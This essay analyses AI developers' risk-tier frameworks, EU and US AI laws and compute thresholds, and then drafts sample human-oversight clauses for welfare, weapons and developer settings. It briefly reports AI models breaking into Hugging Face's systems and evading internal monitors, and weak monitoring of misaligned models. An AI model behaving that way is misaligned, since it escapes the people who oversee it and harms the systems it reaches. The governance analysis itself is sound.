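Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 introduced "AI Safety Levels" (ASL), which the company said it had modelled loosely on biosafety levels. Because Anthropic named its source, a comparison can fairly describe features of biosafety levels that ASL lacks as losses, although the company claimed only a loose resemblance.

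ASL-1 was for models that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as chess programs. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but gave users little they could not find with a search engine. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act by itself to a limited degree. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model.

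Anthropic kept biosafety's system of matching precautions to levels of danger, but it left out the outside oversight used in biology. The company wrote the levels, tested its own models and judged its own precautions. Its board had to approve changes to the policy, but there was no committee with outside members and no funder who could withdraw money. Anthropic added one duty that biosafety levels lack, a promise to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

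OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which acknowledged earlier work on responsible scaling policies. Both companies have since rewritten their tiers.

| Version | Levels | Promise to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | ASL-1 to ASL-3, with ASL-4 to follow | Pause training if safeguards fall behind |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | "ASL" now means a set of safeguards, which separate ability thresholds trigger | Kept, with temporary measures allowed |
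| Anthropic, March and May 2025 | More thresholds for weapons and AI research; narrower security standard at ASL-3 | Kept |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Safeguards for the most dangerous abilities become recommendations to the whole industry | No general promise; a delay only under certain conditions |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Low, medium, high and critical, in four areas of risk | No release above medium and no further development above high, both measured after safeguards |
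| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical, in three areas | No release at High without sufficient safeguards; a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards |

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used one label for both the model and its safeguards. The October 2024 version separated the two, which brought the policy closer to the biosafety system it was modeled on. Biologists rank microbes by "risk group" and use biosafety levels for the precautions, since the same virus can need different precautions in different experiments.

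Other changes made the policy easier to satisfy. Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 in advance. When it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, saying that it could not rule out the need for them, the policy listed abilities that would require ASL-4 but did not describe the ASL-4 safeguards. Eight days before that release, Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but a biosafety laboratory that changed its level 3 rules in the week before its first level 3 experiment would have to justify the change to someone.

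The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It would still delay a model if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In exchange, it promised to publish regular risk reports and to have outsiders review them in some cases.

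The argument about rivals is reasonable, and OpenAI makes a version of it too. But it makes Anthropic's duty depend on its competitors as well as on its own safeguards. A biosafety committee would not let a laboratory handle Ebola on an open bench just because another laboratory was doing so.

### OpenAI drops "medium"

OpenAI's 2023 framework scored each model's risk twice, before and after safeguards. Staff would run the same tests both times and look for the worst result anyone could produce. OpenAI could release a model only if its second score was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or below.

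The 2025 version removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is a strange description of medium, which had been the highest level allowed for any release. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the new version's clearer risk categories, while others were concerned.

The 2025 version keeps part of the ceiling. Before release, a model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI itself judges whether they are sufficient. Assessing safeguards this way may be a better approach, because they make an ability harder to misuse but don't remove it. But the old rule required a second score that an auditor could reproduce, whereas "sufficiently" has no fixed measure, so the duty is weaker in that respect even if OpenAI's safeguards are stronger.

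OpenAI also weakened its commitment to outside review. In 2023 it said independent third parties would audit its scores. In 2025 it promised outside testing only for releases that it thinks warrant it, and only "when available and feasible".

OpenAI also changed its list of dangers, giving AI that speeds up AI research its own category. It moved nuclear threats and an AI's ability to survive and replicate to a second list, for dangers that it studies but doesn't yet tie to fixed thresholds. It removed persuasion from the framework, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which dates from 2024 and sets "Critical Capability Levels" for each kind of danger, by contrast added harmful manipulation in September 2025.

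A further clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's. These conditions are fairly demanding as written, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

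### The first "Critical" model

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest tier, Critical, for the first time. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this tier for cyberattacks. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

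The two versions of the framework would have treated this model differently.

| Question | 2023 version | 2025 version | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as Critical? | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in all software, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack by itself | The same, except that "many hardened real-world critical systems" replaces all software | Applied the 2025 definition |
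| Can development continue? | Only once safeguards bring the risk down to high | Only once OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused the work that lacked stricter controls and continued the rest |
| Can OpenAI release it? | Only if the risk after safeguards is medium or below | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Judged that they did, and released it |
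| Who outside checks? | Independent auditors | Outside testers, if OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible | Said it would have government agencies and selected organisations test the model |

The 2025 definition is stricter. Probably no model could break into all software, so a very dangerous model might have stayed at "high" under the first half of the 2023 definition. The second half, on new kinds of attack, hardly changed.

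The promise to halt is harder to judge. On 7 August OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet its new security controls. Separately, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)). That run restarted on 28 August. These were significant delays, and few companies have held back work on their best product for safety reasons. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored.

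But the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified a Critical standard, and some development of Astra continued throughout. If the controls of 7 August were that standard, the halt ended the day it began. If the standard was the fuller account in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI published it after restarting the large run. OpenAI may well have settled the standard internally before then, and the framework does not require it to publish the standard. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI kept its promise, mainly because OpenAI decides when the promise ends.

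OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, when it suspected that Astra had reached that tier, it still described the update as future work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way.

The loss of "medium" matters most at release. In cybersecurity, a model was rated medium if it made attackers more productive, for example by halving the time a task takes. To release Astra under the 2023 rule, OpenAI would have had to show that its safeguards lowered the model's risk by two levels. It might have managed this. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the 2023 version accepted restricted access as a safeguard. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to trick a model into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of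 forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, and additional filters back up those refusals. But OpenAI no longer calculates a score after safeguards, so nobody can compare the result with the old limit.

OpenAI did disclose in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers instructed it to. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that new safeguards for use inside the company included encrypting the model and requiring it to pass alignment tests before staff can use it.

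In December, outside evidence on the rating came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the hardest simulated company network it had built. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

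The test used one simulated network with no active defenders, which falls short of "many hardened real-world critical systems". A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The test therefore supports the rating but doesn't prove it. The institute had to switch off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what they can do, so the result bears only on the tier and not on whether those safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had more reason to be lenient about the safeguards than about the rating, because a high rating does little to restrict a company that can then approve its own safeguards.

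### Tiers return to law

Legislators in the EU, California and New York have since built on the company frameworks. Their laws set an outer tier, mostly based on how much computation was used to train a model. Within that tier, developers still define finer tiers based on what their models can do.

In the EU, the outer tier consists of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act requires their providers to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The July 2025 code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how they can meet these requirements.

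The code clearly borrows from company policies. Signatories must write a safety framework and define risk tiers for each systemic risk in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. A company that already had a system of tiers like Anthropic's could keep much of it.

The code also includes some things that the companies had left out or dropped. Every signatory must assess four named risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion, a very similar risk, from its own framework in April 2025 and signed the code a few months later. Signatories must send their frameworks and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. They normally also need independent evaluators, unless a model is demonstrably similar to one already known to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The Commission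 can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which no outsider can do under a company framework.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) leaves more to the company. A large developer must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to recognise catastrophic risk, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The law does not set those thresholds or specify what must happen when a model crosses one, but it does require the developer to follow its own framework. If the developer makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard eight days before a release, but it would have had to justify the change publicly within a month.

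New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, mostly follows California's law, but it adds a state office to oversee developers and gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents, rather than California's 15 days. The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition was the closest either state came to turning a company's promise not to release a dangerous model into law. The governor negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the text into line with California's.

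| Question | US biosafety levels | Company frameworks | EU rules on systemic risk | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Mainly institutions that take federal money | The company, by its own choice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Frontier developers, with most duties for large ones |
| Whom does it protect? | Laboratory staff and the public | The public | The public in the EU | The public |
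| What triggers the duty? | Work with a hazardous microbe | A dangerous ability in a model | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Training above 10²⁶ operations |
| What must the duty holder do? | Work at a suitable level | Apply the safeguards for the tier | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a framework and follow it |
| What proof must it give? | A risk assessment | Whatever it promised to publish | A framework and a report on each model, if it follows the code | A published framework, and a report on each new frontier model |
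| Who checks? | A committee with outside members, and the NIH | The company, and reviewers it invites | The Commission's AI Office | The state attorney general |
| What follows a breach? | Loss of funding | Whatever the company decides | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, and possibly withdrawal of the model | Up to $1 million per violation |

### What a computing threshold misses

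Legislators chose computation because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but can test for dangerous abilities only once the model exists. The main part of training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable values) and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but only about a quarter of California's.

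Kaplan disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of Anthropic's Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which puts them below California's line. According to a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which the laws also count.

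California's law defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. No other criterion makes a model below the threshold a frontier model. The test of $500 million in yearly revenue only determines which developers of frontier models have the heavier duties. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were therefore not "frontier models" in California, regardless of their capabilities. New York uses the same computation threshold.

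The word "most" allows for some larger models, and a single model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. It would then have to publish a framework for its frontier models. If that framework also promised safeguards for smaller models, the attorney general could arguably enforce the promise. Oddly, the smaller models would then be covered only because the company had chosen to include them.

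The EU's rules can cover more models. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have systemic risk, though its provider can try to show otherwise. The total is cumulative, and a recital includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The Commission can also designate models below 10²⁵, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, using criteria such as test performance, autonomy and number of users. It is unclear from Kaplan's statement how many Claude models fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

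California's legislators knew that the figure would become outdated, so from January 2027 a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, though any change would require the legislature to act. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, below even the European threshold. A fixed threshold would therefore exempt more dangerous models each year, unless developers kept spending more on training.

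Anthropic wants the threshold lowered. According to McCandlish, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the company called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has proposed 10²⁵ since June. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for requesting a rule it expects to bind it more tightly than most rivals, though a lower threshold would also cover smaller competitors if the revenue test were also lowered.

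McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Lowering the threshold might not have been enough without also changing California's definition of a critical safety incident. That definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test, and this incident began in a test and hurt nobody physically. The European code comes closer to covering what happened, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model.

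### Who should set the tiers

The case for letting companies set their own tiers is that they can act faster and know more than legislatures or regulators. OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that Astra might be Critical and announced stricter controls the next day. No legislature could have acted that quickly, and no regulator had access to the evaluation results as they arrived. California's threshold took effect in January 2026, and by December it did not cover most of that year's Claude models. Companies also learn from one another quickly. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI cited Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its own reports on capabilities and safeguards, and credited Meta's policy with helping to shape its criteria for tracking a danger.

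Another reason is the limits of testing. Microbiologists can rank a virus using evidence from people it has already infected, but a new model has no such history. OpenAI treats any single capability test as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. Risk levels fixed in a statute would have to rest on guesses, and the 2023 framework called its own thresholds speculative.

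The history of the frameworks is a reason not to leave the tiers to companies. Anthropic removed its general promise to pause and OpenAI removed its ceiling on releases, both while the models were becoming more dangerous and without needing anyone else's permission. Some of the new wording is probably better, but a limit offers the public little protection if the company that wrote it can change it just before reaching it.

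Outside review could answer part of this criticism, and the best evidence of how well it works comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR also first proposed responsible scaling policies, as OpenAI acknowledges. In October 2026 it published a review of one section of Anthropic's risk report, which had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.)

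METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but it did not accept much of Anthropic's reasoning. It thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is worrying for a system of tiers, because each new model weakens the protection that limited ability provides.

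METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the published report, and because of them it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for giving reviewers confidential access. It also suggests that laws that rely mainly on publication, such as California's, will miss a lot of evidence.

The access still depends on the company. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study the following month, the reviewers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of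 AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic now says it will embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

Even with full access, METR can only publish its opinion. If it had concluded in October that the risk was high, Anthropic could have carried on anyway. By contrast, the outside members of a biosafety committee vote on whether an experiment goes ahead, and a notified body can refuse a certificate for a heart valve.

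## How to draft a borrowed term so that its duties survive

A biosafety committee can stop an experiment because the NIH guidelines give it that power. A rule that copied only the phrase "biosafety level" would not give any committee that power. A drafter who borrows a safety term therefore has to make several choices, and it helps to make them in order.

### Borrow the word or only the duty

Drafters who borrow a familiar word have less to explain and argue over, and can sometimes rely on existing court decisions and trained inspectors. But readers may assume duties that the new text lacks, as with the AI Act's "high-risk" label. Writing out the duty without the word avoids this, but the text is longer and courts have no earlier cases to guide them.

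A term is worth borrowing if the new regime has an institution that can do what the old regime's institution did. A drafter who also wants the old case law to apply should cite the source, for example "human intervention within the meaning of Article 22 of the GDPR". A sign of a bad choice is that officials explain the term by describing the old regime's practice but cannot point to anything in the new text that requires it.

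### Define the term or leave it open

Duty holders use a definition to work out what to do, and inspectors use it to decide what to look for. To make that possible, drafters usually replace their real aim with something easier to observe. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour, for example, is an imperfect stand-in for safe driving, but police can enforce it far more easily than "drive safely". *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law and AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where following the stand-in no longer serves the aim.

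In one of the article's cases, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1967 not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a circuit. An object is not "in orbit" until it has circled the Earth once, so the missile complied with the treaty, even though it could evade American early warning systems. The Soviets did not agree to a ban that named such missiles until 1979.

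"In the loop" can fail in the same way. The phrase is meant to ensure that somebody thinks about the decision, but a clerk who approves everything satisfies its literal wording.

The article recommends using fewer stand-ins, acknowledging when a term is a stand-in, stating the rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule regularly and making it quick to update. It concedes that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. Quick updating also has a drawback, because whoever can tighten a rule quickly can usually loosen it just as quickly.

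Replacing a measure that no longer works may not be enough either. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that measures degrade once people optimise for them, so an oversight system must be able to detect when its own instruments are failing. A drafter can help by requiring two measures that are hard to manipulate together, such as reviewers' test results and the share of appeals that succeed.

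### When vagueness is the better choice

Some drafters leave a term open on purpose, as Moyes did to get states talking. *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) gives the best defence of doing so. States often find it easier to accept a general principle first and settle its content later. They agreed on a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. An open term can also adapt to technology that nobody foresaw. The law of war already forbids weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate", which rules out the extreme cases and leaves room for disagreement about the rest.

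In *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, the campaign group Article 36 similarly wanted the weapons talks to produce a short, clear core text from which states could develop operational content.

Crootof illustrates the problem with three states that all accept meaningful human control but disagree about what it requires. One requires a person to approve every action, another requires a person who can veto actions, and the third considers the original programming sufficient. Practice does not always settle such disputes. When campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were already unlawful as indiscriminate weapons, the United States answered that self-disarming mines were not. Most states eventually banned anti-personnel mines through a separate treaty.

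Crootof would limit the vagueness with an "interpretive floor", under which no reading of human control may weaken the existing rules that protect civilians. If a guided missile would kill fewer bystanders than a piloted bomber, an army should not have to choose the bomber for the sake of control. Drafters in other fields can use floors too, because people who disagree about a term's meaning can often agree on what it excludes. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI contain such a floor, under which adding a person who cannot overturn a system's output does not take the system out of the high-risk class.

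Someone will supply the missing content only if they have the power and a reason to do so. A court can supply it once a person with the right to sue brings a case, which may take years. The GDPR had applied for more than five years before the EU's Court of Justice decided the SCHUFA case. Someone who never learns that software refused her claim will not bring a case.

Standards bodies can act before anyone is harmed, but they are also slow. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains that in the EU, the Commission requests a standard, which is then drafted, put through an enquiry, voted on and published before it is cited in the EU's Official Journal. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes what can happen in the meantime when an agency screens for benefit fraud and no standard defines adequate human review. The agency or its vendor writes its own account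 of how it handles flagged cases. When the harm becomes visible, courts and regulators turn to that account, so the regulated party has in effect written the standard.

A scheduled review at least has a date, though a date achieves little if nothing happens when the reviewers miss it.

Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund (2024), in *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act*, accept that law in a fast-moving field needs flexible devices like these, but warn that they make it less predictable. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that law must also build the institutions that generate rules. For a drafter, this means naming who will define the open term and by when, and adding a strict rule that applies until they do. The interim rule gives regulated companies a reason to want the definition finished, because they would otherwise lose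 nothing by delay.

### Name the duty holder and the person protected

The clause "A human shall remain in the loop" does not oblige anyone in particular to put the human there. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the result with a case in which a ration shop in India denied someone food through the Aadhaar identity system and no identifiable person bore effective responsibility.

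A duty placed on an organisation binds the body that controls the budget for reviewers. A duty placed on a named official gives one person a strong reason to act, but she may be blamed for a shortage of reviewers she couldn't prevent. The duty should fall on whoever controls the cause of the problem. New York's proposed rules for laboratories that examine cell samples for cancer follow this principle by requiring the laboratory director to set a maximum workload for each person who screens slides (Wadsworth Center, 2026).

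A public body may both use a system and judge it. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) recommends recording who justifies the assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. If the same name is recorded for the first two roles, the drafter should assign one of them to someone else.

A rule that names the person it protects gives that person a claim of her own. Naming "the public" instead is reasonable when the harm would fall on everybody, as in a pandemic, but then only an authority can enforce the rule. It was the wrong choice if people who have clearly suffered harm have no right to complain.

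### Fix the trigger

A narrow trigger keeps costs down but encourages organisations to avoid it, as they do when they add a clerk so that a decision is not "solely" automated. A broad trigger catches trivial uses and can create more paperwork than inspectors can handle. The safest trigger is usually one that the duty holder cannot avoid without changing what happens to the protected person. "Refuses a benefit" is such a trigger, because the agency can avoid it only by paying the benefit.

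The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" has a similar advantage, because engineers can test whether a weapon responds to people without first deciding whether it is lawful.

### State the proof, the checker and the consequence

Documents are easy to produce and mostly prove good intentions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists better evidence, including how often reviewers reject the output and why, how long they take, and whether they have the authority to decide freely. No single figure is enough, since reviewers can also change output that was already right. A rejection rate of zero is more informative, because an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) says of software testing.

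Duty holders know their systems best but tend to judge themselves leniently, so a common compromise is to let them run the tests and have an outsider repeat some.

American rules for medical laboratories connect proof and consequence well. In bacteriology, a proficiency test score below 80% is unsatisfactory, and so is failing to take part, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, so a laboratory can't avoid a bad result by staying away. For cervical smears, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) let the authorities remove this testing from a laboratory's certificate and suspend public insurance payments for it. This limited sanction is easier to use than closing the whole laboratory. If nobody has ever imposed a large maximum fine, the drafter probably chose the wrong consequence.

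### A welfare clause, redrafted

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI agent to read claims, collect documents and propose decisions. The bill requires only that "a human shall remain in the loop". The agency gives one official 400 cases in an eight-hour day, so she has 72 seconds to review each one, including the payslips, the lease and the doctor's letter. She approves nearly everything, and the agency has still complied with the bill.

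A better version could read as follows.

1. The purpose of these rules is that nobody loses a benefit through an error that a competent official with enough time would have noticed. The figures below serve that purpose and do not replace it.
2. If an AI agent has made, recommended or helped to prepare a decision to refuse, reduce or stop a benefit, the Agency must not give effect to it until an official with authority to decide otherwise has examined the claimant's file and approved the decision.
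3. The Agency must not give an official more than 40 files in a working day of at least eight hours. Within that limit, officials must also examine a random 5% of the claims that the agent grants.
4. Every quarter, the Agency must mix fictional files into the officials' work. Together, the officials must catch at least 80% of the planted errors, including missing facts, and overturn no more than 2% of the correct decisions. The Agency must publish the results and the time spent on each file.
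5. The Agency must give the claimant its reasons in plain language. Within 60 days, she may have an official who took no part in the decision decide her claim afresh. A benefit already in payment continues until then.
6. If the Agency fails a quarterly test, its director must stop the agent's work on the decisions in clause 2. The Benefits Inspectorate may order this at any time. Officials must then decide claims without the agent and re-examine every refusal since the last test the Agency passed.
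7. The Inspectorate must inspect the records and run its own test every year. A decision that breaches clause 2 or 3 has no effect, and the Agency must pay what it owes with interest. After two failed tests in a row, the Agency may not use the agent for these decisions until the Inspectorate certifies its review.
8. The figures in clauses 3 and 4 expire after two years. Until the Inspectorate has confirmed or replaced them, the Agency may not use the agent for these decisions.

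Clause 1 tells a court how to read the rest, and admits that the figures are stand-ins.

Clause 2 answers four of the seven questions. It binds the Agency, protects the claimant, applies to any decision that leaves her worse off, and requires a real approval. Because it includes the words "helped to prepare", there is no advantage in calling the agent's output a mere suggestion.

Limiting approval to adverse decisions keeps the workload in clause 3 manageable. If the agent proposes 100 refusals and 300 grants a day, officials must examine the 100 refusals and 15 of the grants. Three officials can do this if each reviews up to 40 files a day and spends 12 minutes on each. Approving all 400 would take ten officials. New York's draft allows 80 cervical slides over no less than eight hours, an average of at least six minutes a slide.

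The sample of grants matters because claimants may have to repay money they received by mistake. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food benefits, suggests that the sample is worth the effort. When reviewers saw only the cases that AI had flagged, 17 jurisdictions met the target if reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors they saw, and 21 did if reviewers corrected all of them. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised the number to 24 even at the 60% rate.

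The planted files in clause 4 must include omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that in legal drafting, nothing in a text points to a fact missing from it, so the reviewer has to redo the work to find the omission. An official who sees only the agent's summary would never learn of a doctor's letter that the agent ignored.

Three officials together have time for about five planted files a day, or 300 in a quarter of 60 working days, and half of those would contain errors. Pooling the officials' results makes the test much more reliable. An official who catches only 60% of errors would still reach 80% on ten faulty files about one time in six, but a team with the same catch rate would almost never do so on 150.

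The 80% catch rate comes from the laboratory rule and is a starting point, to be replaced with a pilot's results. At that rate, and with a wrongful overturn rate of 2%, review removes more errors than it adds as long as the agent gets more than about 2.4% of these cases wrong. If the agent's error rate falls below that, the Inspectorate will need to rethink the figures.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The redraft leaves this out because 100 of the 115 real files are proposed refusals, so an official could guess the machine's recommendation. Hiding it properly would mean adding many more proposed grants to the pile and hiring people to read them.

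Clause 5 gives the claimant a different decision-maker, which *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* also recommends. The paper warns against judging an appeal system by the number of cases, because people may not know the procedure or may fear the consequences of using it. Continued payment removes some of that fear, but it also means the Agency will sometimes pay people who turn out not to qualify.

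Clause 6 gives the director a duty, not just a power, to stop the agent, because an official can always find a reason not to use a power. The clause also implicitly requires the agency to keep its caseworkers, because without them it could not switch off the agent without also stopping benefits.

Fining the Agency might only take money from the budget that pays claimants, so clause 7 uses back payment and loss of the agent instead.

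Clause 8 sets an expiry date because workload limits become outdated. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that the American limit of 100 slides a day dates from before semi-automated screening. Regulators set a limit of 200 for the first such device in 2003 and 170 for another five years later. A better agent might likewise justify more than 40 files. Because the Agency wants to keep its agent, the expiry date will lead it to press the Inspectorate to finish the review.

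### The same sentence in a weapons text

Taken literally, "a human shall remain in the loop" would ban every weapon that the Geneva drafts cover. States that want such a ban should write it as one. Others would need something closer to this:

> A commander who understands the weapon's likely effects must order each attack. The order must specify the types of target, the area, the period and the number of engagements, and may not authorize more than [number] hours or [number] engagements. The commander must be able to stop the weapon throughout the attack. Each state must report its tests and all unintended engagements to the treaty's secretariat every year, and must compensate civilians harmed by a breach.

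Negotiators would bargain mostly over the numbers in brackets, which determine whether destroying forty trucks counts as one attack or many. The requirement of understanding fills a gap that Article 36 found in the November 2024 draft. Nobody can appeal a missile strike after it happens, so this version puts nearly all the protection before the strike. The equivalent of a workload limit would be a cap on how many weapons one commander may supervise at once.

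### The same sentence in a developer's framework

A developer's agents take far too many actions for people to approve each one, so the sentence has to pick out the few that matter:

> The company must prevent its agents from submitting anything to a live outside system, acquiring computing power or changing their own monitoring until an employee outside the project approves the action. If nobody answers, the agent waits. The company must check its logs every day and, within 72 hours of finding an unapproved action, notify anyone outside the company whom it affected.

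Making the agent wait protects reviewers from the pressure of a growing queue. If an action can't wait for a competent reviewer to assess it, the company should set limits beforehand rather than pretend that someone approved it. The company should put the promise in its published safety framework, where California's attorney general can enforce it.

### A checklist for someone else's draft

- Cross out the borrowed term. Does the sentence still oblige anyone to do anything?
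- Compare the draft with its source, and ask the drafter to account for every missing duty.
- Find the duty holder. Do they control the staff, money or software that compliance requires?
- Work out the cheapest way to comply. Would the protected person notice any difference?
- Look for a way to avoid the trigger while treating that person exactly as before.
- Divide the working day by the number of cases.
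- Ask which result would prove that the safeguard had failed, and who outside the organisation would see it.
- For every open term, look for a named body, a deadline and an interim rule.
- Imagine a breach next Tuesday. Who finds out, who can stop the system, and what happens to the people it has already harmed?
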